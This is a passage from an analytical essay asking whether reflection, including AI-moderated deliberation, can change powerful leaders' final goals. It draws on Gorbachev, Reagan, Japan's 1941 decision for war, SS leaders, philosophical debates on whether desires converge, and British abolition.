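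Fishkin's team uses AI for the more modest job of moderating discussions. In the Deliberative Polls, a human moderator decides who speaks next and whether the group has covered both sides. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, examines whether an automated moderator can produce some of the same effects in online video discussions. Automated online discussions would save the cost of flights, hotels and human moderators, so many more people could take part. Cost is not the obstacle for a cabinet of 20. Its reason to use an automated moderator would be independence from the leader, to whom a human moderator might owe their job. The automated moderator would be independent only if the leader couldn't change its instructions.

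The Habermas Machine works with the opinions people give it, and the automated moderator supports a discussion among equals. Neither questions one leader about her goals, as an adviser could. If groups do well with these systems, that is evidence that AI can organise an argument, but only weak evidence that it can persuade a powerful person to want something else.

### From volunteers to leaders

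The people in Dallas had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A Republican who came to favour admitting refugees didn't have to tell his friends, whereas a minister who did the same might lose both his job and his friends. Fishkin and colleagues point out that elected representatives usually care more about being re-elected than about winning the argument, and that party discipline leaves them little room to deliberate.

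In *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, however, Bächtiger and Beste (2017) argue that politicians and ordinary citizens can both deliberate well when institutions suit the task. Leaders also have more reason than ordinary voters to study an issue, because their decisions may determine what happens. One voter among millions has little reason to study trade policy, because her vote will almost certainly make no difference. A Deliberative Poll gives her a reason by making her one of 13 voices in a discussion group.

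Power may also make reasoning worse. Niemeyer and colleagues report that when an issue was complex, planning for a forum to affect policy directly may have made its members reason less well. This is the only result here about what happens when ordinary people gain some power, and it is tentative. Whether a forum used group-building exercises was closely related to how its members were due to vote, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But the finding would make sense if people who expect to decide something start bargaining before they have thought the issue through.

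The conditions that seem to have made the Dallas participants warmer towards each other are also hard to reproduce between rivals. Two governments racing for the same technology are seldom equals, and they may have no common task. Officials can create one, such as asking both delegations to work out how an inspector could detect a secret data centre. The delegations would then be cooperating on a problem that both might want to solve, even if they hoped to use the solution differently.

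Losing the new opinions within ten months would matter less for some decisions than for others. If a leader signs an agreement while the arguments are fresh, it will still exist after her views have drifted back, and she may keep to it because of the consequences of breaking it. A policy of restraint that she has to renew every month is more vulnerable, because each renewal gives her colleagues, the same people who surrounded her before, another chance to talk her out of it.

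## Leaders who learned, and leaders who were warned and went on

Some leaders keep renewing a policy of restraint. Mikhail Gorbachev kept cutting Soviet forces although many of his generals objected, and Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, spent much of his second term negotiating with it. Other leaders have heard their own experts predict disaster and gone ahead anyway. Unlike the volunteers in Dallas, these leaders had much to lose, and they left diaries, minutes and memoirs that historians can compare with what they did. But nobody randomly assigned them to reflect, so every case has at least one rival explanation.

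### Simple and complex learning

Scholars of foreign policy also distinguish learning that changes means from learning that changes ends. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, applied this distinction to relations between the nuclear superpowers. In simple learning, leaders use new information to adapt their means without changing their deeper goals, as when a government finds that its bombers are vulnerable and moves its warheads to submarines. In complex learning, they notice that their goals conflict and set new priorities, as when a government decides it can't be safe while its rival is frightened, and so stops trying to be stronger.

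But the second government still wants to be safe, so it has given up only an instrumental goal. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, similarly describes complex learning as rivals becoming ready to give up some goals to achieve others, and redefining the national interest to serve higher values. Complex learning therefore changes higher-level goals than simple learning does, but it can fall well short of changing a final goal.

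The Arab-Israeli wars leave much unexplained, even though the leaders plainly did learn. Bar-Siman-Tov asks why four wars between 1948 and 1970 did not lead the two sides to reconsider, while the war of 1973 did. The 1973 war may have hurt more, or the leaders of the time may have been more sensitive to the pain. The indecisive result may have mattered, or the American mediator, Henry Kissinger. In 1979 Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty that returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had tried and failed to regain it by war, so at least this goal had survived the change of policy.

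Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, reviewed the research on whether leaders learn from history. He says people learn when experience changes their beliefs, their confidence in those beliefs, or their skills and procedures, a definition Bar-Siman-Tov adopts. He distinguishes causal learning, about what leads to what, from diagnostic learning, about the situation and other people's intentions and strength. People can learn in either way without changing their goals, and what they learn may be false. Harry Truman, Anthony Eden, John Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and George Bush faced five very different crises, and all invoked the lessons of Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler in 1938. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, object that such lessons usually single out one cause of an event that had many.

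Levy warns that measuring how a person's beliefs fit together is difficult and slow, and requires a great deal of data. He also points out that a leader can match means to ends by finding a better strategy or by settling for more realistic goals. A leader who lowers her goals because she can't reach them may raise them again when she can.

Even a proven change of belief may not explain a change of policy. Bar-Siman-Tov, extending Levy's scheme, describes four steps by which learning leads to policy change. Experience changes what leaders believe, they conclude that they need a new policy to reach their objectives, they adopt one and overcome the obstacles to it, and political institutions then mobilise support. The process can stop at any step, and a leader under pressure can change policy without changing her mind. Anyone who claims that learning caused a policy therefore has to show that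 it did. Bar-Siman-Tov regards far-reaching changes in how leaders define the national interest as extremely rare.

### Gorbachev's new thinking

When Gorbachev took power in March 1985, Soviet doctrine treated world politics as a struggle between classes that socialism would eventually win. He came to argue that the interests all people share, above all survival, should take priority over the interests of any class. Scanlan (1989) reports in *Gorbachev's "New Political Thinking" and the Priority of Common Interests* that half of Gorbachev's book *Perestroika* deals with the international side of this "new thinking". Gorbachev also concluded that Soviet weapons could make the country less safe by frightening other countries.

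His conduct changed too. In 1987 he signed a treaty that banned a whole class of nuclear missiles and required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many as the United States. The next year he told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

The political scientist Janice Gross Stein explains this as learning. She argues that Gorbachev had few fixed opinions about security when he took office, listened to experts, badly wanted a calmer world so that he could reform his country, and learned by acting and watching what happened. His negotiations over missiles fit this description. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, he would agree to remove medium-range missiles only if Reagan accepted limits on the American missile-defence programme. Reagan refused. Gorbachev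 dropped the condition early in 1987, and the two leaders signed a treaty that December.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give more weight to economic decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s. By common estimates the armed forces took 15 to 20% of national output, against about 6% in the United States, and the allies in Eastern Europe needed expensive support. Western companies were also gaining from international production networks that Soviet firms could not join. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these pressures would have made retreat attractive to almost any Soviet leader, and they point to officials and officers who were unenthusiastic about the new thinking but still accepted the need for cuts. They accept that ideas changed, but think this happened largely because the country could no longer afford the policies based on the old ones.

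Economic decline explains the cuts better than it explains how far Gorbachev went, because Soviet leaders still had a choice about how to respond to it. His predecessors had also presided over a slowing economy and kept arming, and North Korea, a much poorer state, has gone on putting its army first. The men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, including his defence minister and the head of the KGB, knew at least as well as he did how bad the economy was, and they tried to hold the Soviet Union together by force.

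That still doesn't show that Gorbachev acquired a new final goal. In Stein's account, he was eager to learn about security because he wanted domestic reform, which makes the new thinking a better means to something he already wanted. Even putting common interests first could be instrumental, since a nuclear war would destroy socialism along with everything else.

Gorbachev's refusal to use force in Eastern Europe is a better candidate for a changed goal. By 1990 his foreign policy was no longer rescuing his reforms and was giving his opponents at home a grievance, but he kept to it. He even agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO, the Western alliance. If he valued restraint only because it helped reform, he had less and less reason to continue. But he also had practical reasons to continue, since West Germany offered about 15 billion marks in aid and credit for the withdrawal of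 Soviet troops, and reversing course would have been dangerous. His restraint was also incomplete. Soviet troops killed more than 100 people in Baku in January 1990, after he had declared a state of emergency there. A year later they killed 14 in Vilnius, in an attack he denied ordering.

The Soviet government's outlook also changed because Gorbachev replaced the people in it. Within months of taking office he gave the foreign ministry to Eduard Shevardnadze, who had almost no diplomatic experience and shared his views. In May 1987 a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister. Bar-Siman-Tov, drawing on Stein, says that one leader's learning has to take hold in the main political agencies and in a dominant coalition before it can change policy. A historian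 comparing documents from 1984 and 1988 may therefore see a change in the government's views even though few of its members changed theirs.

### Reagan in 1983 and 1984

Reagan changed his tone more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't have caused the change. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan spoke about the common interests of the United States and the Soviet Union and the need for dialogue. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they had much to talk about.

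In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer traces the change to the previous autumn. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. On 10 October, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". That autumn his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's highest-ranking officer, General John Vessey, briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. In his diary, he called the briefing "a most sobering experience". In November, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Western governments later received reports that some Soviet officials had feared a real attack.

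In the most revealing entry, from 18 November, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody in Washington intended to attack. In his memoirs he said he had been surprised to learn that many top Soviet officials were truly afraid of America. In Levy's terms this is diagnostic learning, because Reagan changed his mind about what the other side believed.

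A belief like that can reverse a policy while the goal stays the same. Suppose a president wants only to keep the risk of war as low as possible, and isn't sure whether his rival is an aggressor whom threats hold back or a frightened government whom threats make more dangerous. The chances of war might be:

| Policy | If the rival is an aggressor | If the rival is frightened |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and a build-up | 5% | 15% |
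| Reassurance and talks | 20% | 5% |

If $q$ is the probability that the rival is an aggressor, threats are safer only when

$$5q + 15(1-q) < 20q + 5(1-q)$$

which is true when $q$ is above 40%. A president who puts it at 60% will threaten, and if he then learns enough about the other side's fears to put it at 20%, he will talk. (The percentages are invented.) Like the leader who signs the agreement because a forecast alarms her, he has a new plan and an old goal.

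Reagan's aims do seem to predate the film and the exercise. In April 1981, while recovering from being shot, he wrote to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev by hand to appeal for better relations. In March 1983, months before the film and the exercise, he told Americans he hoped missile defences would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He also kept missile defence as the means he believed in. At Reykjavik he and Gorbachev discussed getting rid of all nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine his missile-defence programme to the laboratory.

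Some of Reagan's officials and some later historians deny that he reversed course. They say he always meant to negotiate once he had rebuilt American strength, and that by 1984 he thought he had. A presidential directive of January 1983 already listed negotiation among the aims of his Soviet policy. Others point to the election of November 1984, when many voters were worried about war. The election can't fully explain the change, because Reagan kept seeking talks after he had won and could not run again. The plan to negotiate from strength is harder to rule out, but it is compatible with Fischer's account. Reagan may always have intended to negotiate, and fear may have made him start sooner and negotiate more earnestly.

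*The Day After* is the one event that isn't clearly a case of diagnostic learning. It was fiction, and Reagan can't have learned much from it about what nuclear weapons do to cities. It made him picture the destruction, as Brandt wanted people to picture the facts about their desires. If he then minded the same risk more, the film had changed how much a goal mattered to him without changing his beliefs. We can't tell from his diary whether he came to think a nuclear war was more likely or only that it would be worse.

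Weinberger, who gave the nuclear briefing, remained deeply suspicious of arms control. He had the same facts as Reagan and more experience working with them. Something other than the information must explain why it moved Reagan and not Weinberger, perhaps Reagan's long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons or a different starting view of the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were during Able Archer. If the danger was smaller than Reagan came to think, he became more careful partly because of a mistake.

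### Japan in 1941

In the summer of 1941, Japan's government had excellent advice. It had opened the Total War Research Institute the year before, and the first class had about 35 promising men from the ministries, the armed forces and private companies, most of them in their thirties. In July and August they formed a mock cabinet to consider a war for the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Each man played a minister in his own field, and their instructors decided how events unfolded.

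They concluded that Japan would do well at first and then lose. The oil would have to reach Japan by sea, and the enemy would sink ships faster than Japanese yards could replace them. The war would become a test of endurance against a far larger economy, and the Soviet Union would join in near the end. Their forecast broadly matched the next four years, though they did not foresee Pearl Harbor or the atomic bombs.

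On 27 and 28 August they presented their findings to the real cabinet of Konoe Fumimaro at the prime minister's official residence. Tojo Hideki, the war minister, listened carefully. According to participants' later recollections, he praised their work but called it a theoretical exercise. He said that war does not go according to plan, and that nobody had been sure of beating Russia in 1904 either, yet Japan had won. He told them not to talk about what they had found. Tojo became prime minister in October and took Japan to war in December.

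Another warning came from an army research group under Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jiro, which had recruited leading economists to compare the warring countries' resources. In reports finished the same summer, the group concluded that Britain and the United States together could sustain a long war and Japan could not. After the war, people who had been involved said that the army had rejected this conclusion and ordered the reports burned. The economic historian Makino Kuniaki found surviving copies and doubts that anyone suppressed them. Their main conclusion was hardly a secret, since magazines had published similar comparisons. The leaders and much of the educated public knew that the American economy was many times larger than Japan's.

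One explanation for the war is that the leaders heard the warnings but preferred more hopeful estimates. In November, officials told an imperial conference that Japan could expect to lose between 800,000 and a million tons of shipping in the first year and less after that, and could keep its economy going. In 1944 it lost almost four million tons. The navy had a reason to accept hopeful estimates, because for decades it had justified its budget by preparing to fight the United States and could hardly say that it couldn't fight them. If this is what happened, the leaders reasoned badly, and an honest adviser with better shipping figures might have helped.

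Makino's more troubling explanation is that the leaders more or less believed the bleak forecasts. In July, Japanese troops had occupied southern Indochina, and the United States had responded by cutting off the oil Japan depended on. The navy's oil reserves would last about two years in peace and less in war. The leaders thought that if they did nothing, Japan would slowly weaken until it had to accept any terms the Americans offered. If they fought, they would very probably lose everything, but there was a small chance that Germany would defeat Britain and the Americans would tire of the war, and then Japan might keep its empire.

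Makino draws on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risks developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one of their experiments, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble's average loss was 3,200. When the same sums were gains, 80% of participants chose the certain 3,000. People tend to gamble to escape a sure loss and to give small probabilities too much weight. A forecast of certain decline in peace and probable ruin in war presents this kind of choice. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared Japan to a patient who would waste away without an operation that might kill him.

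Makino adds that groups can take bigger risks than their members would take alone. In Tokyo, the army, the navy and the ministries had to agree on a policy, and in their meetings it was safer for a speaker to argue firmly for war than to propose backing down.

The leaders might even have chosen war without any bias. Suppose they valued keeping the empire at 100, peace under the embargo at 10, and ruin at 0. They should fight only if they saw more than a 10% chance of success, so with an unbiased estimate of 5%, they would stay at peace. Now suppose an accurate study of the oil reserves convinces them that peace would leave Japan almost helpless and is worth only 3. Their goals and their estimate of success haven't changed, but now they should fight. Advisers who tried to prevent the war by stressing how hopeless Japan's position was may therefore have strengthened the case for it.

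Both explanations leave out that the leaders could, in principle, have met the main American demand by withdrawing from China, and then bought oil again. In October Tojo told the cabinet that withdrawal would throw away everything the army had fought for in China and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. The institute had tested whether Japan could achieve its aims through war, and nobody in the cabinet wanted it to question the aims themselves.

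The journalist Ishibashi Tanzan had already raised the question in 1921, when he argued that Japan should give up its colonies because it earned more by trading with America and the British Empire than by ruling its neighbours. His argument was mostly about means, since he thought Japan would be richer and safer without an empire. Events after 1945 proved him right, and he became prime minister in 1956. If Makino's account is correct, a report making this kind of case, which made peace look better, would have been more likely to stop the war than another that made war look worse. But it might still have failed, because some officers probably no longer saw the empire as a means to wealth or safety. Trade figures would not have moved them, just as a forecast does not move the dominance-seeking leader in the technology race.

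### The educated leaders of the SS

The Japanese leaders went ahead despite expert advice, whereas in Nazi Germany many of the experts gave the orders. The Reich Security Main Office, founded in 1939, combined the Gestapo, the criminal police and the intelligence service of the SS, and organised much of the Holocaust. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of its leaders in *An Uncompromising Generation*. Most were born after 1900. About two thirds had been to university, at a time when very few Germans had, and about a third held doctorates.

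In *Believe and Destroy*, Christian Ingrao followed 80 such men, among them lawyers, economists, historians and geographers. As children they had lived through the First World War and Germany's defeat, and at university in the 1920s many combined serious study with nationalist politics. They came to believe that enemies were trying to destroy the German people and that Nazism would save it. Ingrao treats these beliefs as real motives. The men used their training to write reports on enemies and plan the resettlement of Eastern Europe, and many went east to command the units that shot Jews.

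Otto Ohlendorf, who had studied law and economics, led Einsatzgruppe D, one of the SS's mobile killing units. After the war he testified that it had killed about 90,000 people in a year. At his trial he said it had killed children too because they would grow up and, as the children of murdered parents, be no less dangerous than their parents. His inference from means to end was valid, so better reasoning of this kind, applied to the same end, produces more victims.

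A defender of reason can answer that there was no Jewish conspiracy against Germany, and that people trained to weigh evidence should have seen this. If the men's hatred depended on such false beliefs, as the desire for a fruit depends on the belief that it is delicious, then better reasoning would have removed it. But they kept their beliefs despite having libraries, colleagues and often Jewish teachers or fellow students. It seems at least as likely that many of them believed in the conspiracy because it justified what they already felt. If so, they would have replaced any false claim an adviser corrected with another.

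Ambition is a rival explanation for their conduct. A young lawyer in the depression of the early 1930s had poor prospects, and the SS offered quick promotion. Wildt also stresses the institution, which put men with radical ideas in an office that no court could restrain and then sent them to a war where they could act on those ideas. After 1945 many of the survivors became lawyers, businessmen or officials in West Germany and broke no laws. Few of them showed any sign of remorse, and the collapse of the regime is enough to explain why their conduct changed.

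The SS leaders are strong evidence that knowledge and trained intelligence are not enough to produce decent goals. They are much weaker evidence about reflection, because a student can spend years on a doctorate in contract law without reflecting on what he wants. Nor do they show that education makes people cruel. The SS intelligence service looked for graduates, so the number of graduates in it reflects its recruiting more than the effects of university.

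Some of them did think about ends, however. Werner Best, a lawyer who helped to build the security apparatus, praised what he called heroic realism in a 1930 essay. He held that struggle is the permanent condition of life and that a man should accept it for its own sake, even without hope of victory, and fight his enemies without hating them. This was a considered view about what is worth wanting, and it removed two ordinary restraints: the thought that a fight must be good for something and the unease of noticing one's own hatred. Best may not have reflected well, since he did so among people who agreed with him, and nobody in his circle spoke for those he proposed to fight.

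### What the choice of cases does

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they are a poor guide to how often leaders learn. Suppose a historian studies leaders who made peace with an old enemy and finds that 80% of them had first reconsidered their aims. This doesn't show that reconsidering made a difference, because 80% of the leaders who went on fighting may have reconsidered too. The historian would have to study both groups to find out. Arguing from the abolition of slavery that moral reflection improves societies has the same problem.

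Historians also choose which warnings to write about with hindsight. Everyone who writes about the institute's mock cabinet knows that Japan lost. Tojo's example of 1904 was self-serving but correct, because Japanese leaders had gone to war with Russia at very doubtful odds and won. Historians seldom write about sound forecasts of defeat that luck overturned, or about leaders who gave up a war because of a wrong forecast. A collection of accurate warnings therefore makes every leader who ignored experts look foolish, even though some may have had reason to distrust them.

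Leaders are also more likely to record a change of heart when it makes them look good. In their memoirs, Reagan and Gorbachev both describe having learned something important. A leader who abandoned a humane policy after careful thought would be less likely to write about it, so published recollections probably understate how often reflection makes leaders worse.

Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing a kind of decision and studying its cases without selecting among them. Dan Reiter did so in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), which tests a theory of learning on the alliance choices of small powers in the twentieth century. According to the theory, governments learn mainly from huge events such as world wars, and they draw simple lessons about means, namely which policies succeed and which fail. A change in what a government wanted would be much harder to find with this kind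 of test, because an alliance treaty doesn't record it.

Another approach is to compare people who received the same information at the same time, such as Reagan and Weinberger. For Japan, a historian could check whether, among those who heard the institute's report in August 1941, men who accepted the same odds still disagreed about war that autumn. If they did, that would suggest they wanted different things. This still would not show what reflection does, because the men had been briefed about the war but not asked to reconsider the empire.

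## Whether reflection leads different people to the same goals

Suppose each of Japan's ministers had honestly reconsidered the empire in 1941. Some might have decided, like Ishibashi, that it wasn't worth keeping. Others might have ended up wanting it more, just as Werner Best thought about what is worth wanting and settled on struggle. Reflection that changes leaders' final goals makes them less dangerous only if the new goals are better than the old ones, or at least easier for other people to live with. That would be reasonable to expect if careful thought led everybody towards the same goals, wherever they started.

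### Smith's claim

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational beings would want the same things in the same circumstances. He described a fully rational person as one who deliberates soundly in Williams's sense, knows every relevant fact, is not depressed or apathetic, and tries to make her desires coherent as a whole.

He thought the idea of a good reason required this convergence. If what is desirable depended on what each person happened to want at the start, it would be an accident, and he didn't think an accident could justify anything. Agreement among all living people would not have been enough for him either, because even if they all wanted only pleasure, they might have wanted something else. He thought every possible rational being had to converge.

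In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) examines what it would take for rational people's desires to converge. Differences in taste are easy to reconcile, since a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that a person who likes wine has a reason to visit the wine bar. Ideals are harder to reconcile because they don't depend on what a person happens to like. Someone who hates spinach will happily eat it if she comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. Full convergence would require rational people to agree on which of their desires are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share the ideals. A leader who treats her country's greatness as an ideal would have to give up that ideal or persuade everyone else to share it.

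People can also converge on the same goals and still be in conflict. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves want the same thing in the sense that matters to Smith, but they will still quarrel over the cake. Two leaders who each want their own country to dominate will quarrel too.

Sobel sees no grounds for thinking that good reasons depend on universal agreement. If they did, a person would have no reason to avoid pain after learning that some rational being somewhere had different desires.

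### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is perfectly coherent, makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and enjoys knowing exactly what his victims feel. If such a person is possible, then facts, logic and a vivid imagination are not enough to bring everyone to the same goals. Sharon Street, who discusses him along with other "ideally coherent eccentrics", accepts that he would have reason to torture people, because she thinks reasons depend on what someone values to begin with.

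Smith's demand for coherence rules out some strange desires. *examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post, argues that Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays has an arbitrary preference because he treats like cases differently. Caligula is harder to fault because he treats all his victims alike, whatever the day. If he makes an unfair exception of himself, he could become more consistent by wanting to suffer too.

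A defender of Smith can deny that Caligula is fully rational. *Convergence Ethics and A Priori* (2005) points out that people readily expect careful thinkers to agree about logic and mathematics, and argues that we have just as much reason to expect their desires to converge. But mathematicians who disagree can look for a proof. Hassan makes a similar point about science in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Scientists who disagree usually agree about what kind of evidence would settle the dispute, while people who disagree about morality often don't.

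Caligula, like the superintelligence that counts grains of sand, is a hypothetical case, and hardly any leader resembles him. Conscientious people who start from different principles are much more common, and in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his earlier attempt to prove convergence "a failure" because of them. He describes two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds good grounds to reject them and makes all of his own beliefs and desires fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, and Shcanlon ends up wanting people to follow rules they can justify to one another. We could not say which of them has reasoned badly without already knowing what is desirable.

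Smith has replaced his earlier argument with a narrower one. An agent is something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires, and some agents are better at this than others. An ideal agent would reliably do what it has most reason to do, however its circumstances changed. Smith argues that it could be this reliable only if its later self and the agents around it didn't interfere. He concludes that all ideal agents want everyone to be able to pursue their goals and want not to interfere with anyone, but that they can otherwise want anything.

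If leaders came to want those two things strongly, they would be far safer, and Caligula would have to change or count as a defective agent. But he might not mind being defective by this standard. He needs others not to interfere with him, and he could get that by dominating them. Smith considers domination too fragile, since the dominated may one day become strong enough to resist. That gives a tyrant a reason to be careful, but not a new final goal. Smith also admits that his argument leaves the two desires vague and does not fix how much they weigh against everything else, so two ideal leaders could still disagree about how much risk to impose on each other's citizens.

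### Past agreement as evidence

In 1994 Smith also appealed to history. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights and democracy as stubbornly as they now disagree about other matters, and many of those disputes ended, partly through argument. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths.

Singer had suggested something similar in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Someone who defends her conduct to her neighbours can't just say that it benefits her. She has to give reasons they could accept, which means giving their interests the same weight as her own. Once she reasons this way, she will find it hard to explain why outsiders' interests should count for less. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which may carry people further than they meant to go. Steven Pinker took up the image in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he argued that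 the spread of abstract reasoning helped reduce violence.

The escalator could stop at a consistent form of nationalism. A nationalist can say that everyone, including foreigners, should put their own country first. Her principle is consistent and applies to everybody, but if she leads a country, it may still bring her into conflict with other leaders who share it.

Sobel doubts that past agreement is good evidence for Smith's claim. People have often come to agree because of bad arguments, because the losing side couldn't object, because they already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary, or because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. Much of the agreement also rested on religious authority, which would carry less weight with people who don't share the faith. To support Smith, a historian would need a series of cases in which people from radically different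 cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

Hassan gives examples of how agreement can arise in other ways. Scandinavian nobles had good reason to convert to Christianity between the eighth and twelfth centuries because Christian rulers were rich and powerful. In one experiment, people in a dark room gave very different estimates of how far a point of light had moved, but their estimates converged once they had to announce them to one another.

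The philosopher Michael Huemer replies that such causes can't explain a trend that covers slavery, war, torture and votes for women, and that has reached nearly every country. He thinks the simplest explanation of why slavery ended is that it was unjust and people came to see this. Hassan answers that a single social cause could also explain a broad trend. Equality, for example, may spread from one area to another because it protects the many from the few, which benefits most people. Huemer's explanation could still be true even if others are possible, and the only way to choose between them is to look at what happened in particular cases.

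### The abolition of British slavery

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free about 800,000 enslaved people in British colonies. Argument changed some of those involved. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student preparing for a career in the Church, entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. He entered because he wanted the prize, which he won. Riding to London afterwards, he couldn't stop thinking that if what he had written was true, somebody ought to put an end to slavery. He gave up his career and spent much of his life on the campaign.

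Besides making arguments, Clarkson interviewed sailors about conditions on the ships and helped to circulate a diagram of the *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of captives packed side by side. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and by Clarkson's estimate some 300,000 gave up West Indian sugar. Many of them may have learned only what the trade was like, and opposed it because they already disliked cruelty.

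Religion was important too. Nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee were Quakers, and William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, was an evangelical Anglican. But Christianity had long accommodated slavery. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships after the conversion he dated to 1748, stopped in 1754 because of illness, and did not publicly condemn the trade until 1788. An arm of the Church of England owned a plantation in Barbados. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape argue that religious abolitionists were moved less by concern for all humanity than by a wish to cleanse their own society of sin. If they are right, many people came to oppose slavery without the impartial reasoning that Singer's escalator describes.

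Historians have argued since the 1940s about whether Britain gave up slavery because it no longer paid. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), said that industrial Britain had outgrown its sugar colonies. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it almost 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Economic interest therefore can't easily explain the decision, though it affected the timing. In 1806 the abolitionists got Parliament to ban much of the trade by presenting the ban as a way to hurt France in wartime.

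In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that honour explains why arguments against slavery that had been familiar for decades suddenly began to matter. In his account, the British had come to see slavery as a national disgrace, and working people resented an institution that treated manual labour as degrading. A country that frees its slaves to protect its good name has found a new means to an old goal. The same goal has also led governments to keep fighting wars.

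Enslaved people also pushed Britain toward abolition by rebelling. In Haiti they won their freedom and a state of their own between 1791 and 1804. As many as 60,000 rebelled in Jamaica at Christmas 1831. The authorities there executed more than 300 of them, and missionaries returned to Britain and described what they had seen. Even a minister who cared nothing for the enslaved could now see that maintaining slavery would take ever more troops. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many of the seats that slave-owners had controlled, and many of the members elected that December had promised to vote for abolition. So part of the change came from replacing legislators, as when Gorbachev replaced his ministers.

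The slave-owners are the closest parallel to a leader who stands to lose by being persuaded. As a group, they gave way only when Parliament paid them £20 million. The best counterexample is John Woolman, an American Quaker who visited slave-owning Quakers one by one and persuaded some of them to free the people they owned. But the Philadelphia Quakers eventually had to expel those who refused.

Other slave-owners reflected and moved the opposite way. Early in the nineteenth century, many white Southerners in the United States called slavery a necessary evil. As criticism of slavery grew, their politicians and clergy worked out a fuller defence, and by 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it "a positive good". They may have reasoned badly because they had so much to lose, but so do most leaders who reflect on their goals.

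### Why present agreement may not last

Today almost everybody condemns slavery, and people with very different outlooks value health, prosperity and freedom. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this is poor evidence that people would agree after long reflection.

People with different goals can agree on what to do, partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support a new hospital. But if they had far more power over the world, the first might work towards a life of uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little value in it.

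People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church defended polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to, so the number of nations that oppose slavery partly reflects how many Britain could influence.

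Moral progress may look more impressive than it is, because modern people judge it by modern values, and history by definition has moved towards those. Some changes also don't look like progress. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. The groups that won better treatment could protest, strike and rebel, as enslaved people did in Jamaica, but farmed animals cannot.

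Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers must still be close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Paths that differ by 10 degrees are less than two metres apart after 10 metres and more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

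The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Suppose that each step of reflection moves a person's view at random, but that good arguments also pull it towards the view they support, which we can call 0. Then

$$x_{n+1} = a\,x_n + \varepsilon_n$$

where $x_n$ is her view after $n$ steps, $\varepsilon_n$ is a random move with a typical size of 1, and $a$ is the fraction of her distance from 0 that survives each step. With no pull, $a$ is 1, and the typical gap between two people is $\sqrt{2n}$, which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If arguments remove just a tenth of the distance at each step, $a$ is 0.9 and the gap levels off at about 3, however long they reflect. So the walkers show that agreement now doesn't guarantee agreement later, but whether people would drift apart depends on how strongly arguments pull, and on whether they pull everyone towards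 the same view.

### With or without moral facts

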